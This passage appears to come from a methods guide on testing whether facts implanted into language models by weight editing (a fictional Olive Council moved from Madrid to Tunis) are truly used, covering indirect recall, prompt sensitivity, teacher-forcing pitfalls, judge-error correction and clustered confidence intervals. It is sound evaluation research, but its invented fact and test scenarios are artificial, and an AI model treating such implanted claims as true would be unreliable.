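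The test should divide the score on implanted facts by the control score, because models often fail to combine even facts they know well. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions about familiar facts when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. If an edited version also scored 60% on two-hop questions about implanted facts, it would be combining them as well as it combines familiar facts, but its raw score would look mediocre.

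If C is close to U, a small error in either causes a large error in the formula's result, so the test should leave out any question type that the model can't answer even for control facts. The formula also assumes that guessing works about as well for the control questions as for the others. The control facts have to be about as familiar to the model as the edited fact. A reasonable rule is to choose facts whose answers the unedited model gives about as confidently as the edited model gives "Tunis".

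Each question type should have its own score. Averaging the scores for two-hop questions and aliases would hide the differences the test is designed to find.

### A score for prompt sensitivity

The matching score compares how far a passage moves the model on the implanted fact with how far a similar passage moves it on a control fact. Let P<sub>E</sub>(c) be the probability that the edited model answers "Tunis" after passage c, and P<sub>C</sub>(c) the probability that the unedited model answers "Amsterdam" after the matching passage about the Agency. Let n be the passage about glass. Then

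$$\text{Prompt sensitivity}(c) = \frac{P_E(n)-P_E(c)}{P_C(n)-P_C(c)}$$

A score of 1 means the edited model responds to the evidence as it would for an ordinary fact. A lower score means the evidence changes the edited answer too little, and a higher score means it changes the answer too much. To use invented numbers again, if the press release lowers "Tunis" from 0.90 to 0.60 and its counterpart lowers "Amsterdam" from 0.95 to 0.35, the score is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5.

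The baseline is the passage about glass rather than an empty prompt because any added text can disturb a model's answers. To measure that disturbance separately, the tester should report how much the glass and metro passages each change the results for both facts relative to an empty prompt. These changes should be compared by subtraction, since the control's change should be close to zero and a ratio would be unstable.

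Equal changes in probability can reflect unequal responses to evidence. Suppose "Tunis" falls from 0.70 to 0.30 and "Amsterdam" from 0.95 to 0.55. Both fall by 0.40, which gives a score of 1. But in a Bayesian agent, evidence of a given strength shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount from any starting probability. On that scale, "Tunis" moves by 1.69 and "Amsterdam" by 2.74, which gives a score of 0.62. The logarithmic version is fairer when the starting probabilities differ this much.

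The tester also has to check which answer gains the probability that "Tunis" loses. If a model switches from "Tunis" to "Madrid" after the press release about Athens, it has reverted to its old answer, but the drop in "Tunis" alone would still give it a good score. Applying the same formula to the rise in "Athens" distinguishes this reversion from a switch to "Athens".

The probabilities can come from the model's output for the first word of the answer or from many repeated answers. The temperature setting controls how random a model's word choices are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to get steadier results. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can bias the score.

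### Letting the model finish its answer

Two common shortcuts in scoring make edits look better than they are. The first is teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens. For a target answer with m tokens, o\*<sub>1</sub> to o\*<sub>m</sub>, the usual score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_w P\big(w \mid q,\, o^*_1,\dots,o^*_{j-1}\big) = o^*_j\right]$$

Suppose an edited model would answer the football question with "Real Madrid". If the tester feeds it the start of the correct answer, "Espérance de", and the model continues with "Tunis", the test gives it partial credit for an answer it would not have given on its own.

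The second shortcut is to cut off the model's answer at the length of the target. Any mistake after that point disappears.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* measured the combined effect. On questions that Llama 2 7B originally got wrong, six editors averaged 38.5% under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in the tests that editing papers normally use. Two weak editors pull the average down, but plain finetuning, ROME and MEMIT still scored only between 55% and 61%.

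The paper also changed the conditions one at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above. WISE is an editor that stores new facts in a separate copy of some of the weights.

| Scoring | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, matching tokens | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| With a short instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
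| Model writes freely, cut at the target's length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered these editors' scores by 8 to 25 percentage points. Letting the model finish its answer lowered them more, by 17 to 37 points. In one example, the question was when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and the target was "April 1st". The edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the output off after "April 1st" would have made this wrong answer count as correct.

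Some of the last drop reflects poor writing rather than missing knowledge, because the judge's instructions also count repeated answers as wrong. A model that writes "Tunis" five times is writing badly but has retained the edit, so the tester should record repetition separately from contradiction. Testing practice has begun to change. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free writing as a core metric.

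### When another model does the grading

A string match can grade "Tunis", but a travel plan needs a reader, and with thousands of answers this is usually another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes distort a score. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q<sub>0</sub> the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true score is θ, the expected reported score is

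$$p = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

With q<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> = 0.7, a true score of 0.05 appears as 0.33 and a true score of 0.85 as 0.81. Low scores rise and high scores fall. People can label a sample of answers to estimate the two rates, and solving the equation for θ then gives a corrected score:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to narrow the uncertainty to a range of 0.1.

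The indirect recall score is partly protected from the judge's errors, because they scale and shift all three of its inputs in the same way and so cancel in the formula. With these error rates, the invented scores of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.85 appear as 0.54, 0.33 and 0.81, but the formula still gives 0.21/0.48, or 0.44.

The judge's errors cancel only if they are the same for every model. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of the edited model's wrong answers but only 10% of the others', perhaps because the edited model mentions Tunis in passing while planning a trip to Madrid. The three scores then become 0.54, 0.14 and 0.78, and indirect recall rises from 0.44 to about 0.63.

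An audit by Li and colleagues found that their main judge was sometimes too generous. An expert checked 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with 15, all because the judge had been too generous. In one case, the assistant had no access to a note about an allergy but made a general remark that macarons contain almonds, and the judge counted this as using the note. People should therefore label answers from the edited, unedited and control runs separately, without knowing which is which.

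### How many facts?

Ten questions about the Olive Council provide less evidence than ten independent questions would, because if the edit failed, most of the indirect answers will be wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups of related questions made the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, about three times as large on one reading test and 1.1 times as large on another.

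A textbook formula shows what this can mean for a test of edits. If each fact has m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, then N questions carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 facts, 20 questions about each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions are worth about 95. Adding facts helps much more than adding questions about the same facts.

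The uncertainty calculation should therefore resample facts instead of questions. For 50 implanted facts, a program draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every question about each one it draws. It does the same with the control facts and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give a 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole groups this way.

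With very few facts, even this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard formulas for error bars also fail on small tests, including those with grouped questions. A study of about 20 facts can detect a large difference between two editors, but not a small one. Testing both editors on the same facts and analysing the difference fact by fact makes the comparison more precise, because facts that are hard for one editor are often hard for the other.

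### Reading the results

The table applies only if the edited model answers the direct question correctly and the chained questions have passed the checks on their other links.

| Pattern of results | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Indirect recall near 0, but high scores with the fact in the prompt | The edit taught an answer that the model doesn't use elsewhere |
| Low scores on indirect questions for the edited model, the fact in the prompt and the control facts alike | The questions are too hard, or the model is poor at combining any facts |
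| Indirect recall low, but much higher when the model first states where the Council is based | The model has the fact but doesn't bring it up when needed |
| "Tunis" in reply to the negated question or the question about food, more often than "Madrid" before the edit | Over-triggering |
| The sham edit scores as well as the real one | The model learned a style or a general readiness to accept such claims |
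| Indirect recall near 1, prompt sensitivity near 0 | The fact is usable, but the model ignores evidence against it |
| Indirect recall near 1, prompt sensitivity well above 1 | The fact is usable, but weaker than ordinary knowledge when challenged |
| "Madrid" after the press release about Athens | Reversion, not a response to the evidence |
| The model told to pretend matches the edited model on every question and passage | The test can't distinguish belief from playing along |
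| Both scores near 1, little change after irrelevant text, and a clear difference from the sham edit and the model told to pretend | The model uses the implanted fact much as it uses ordinary knowledge |
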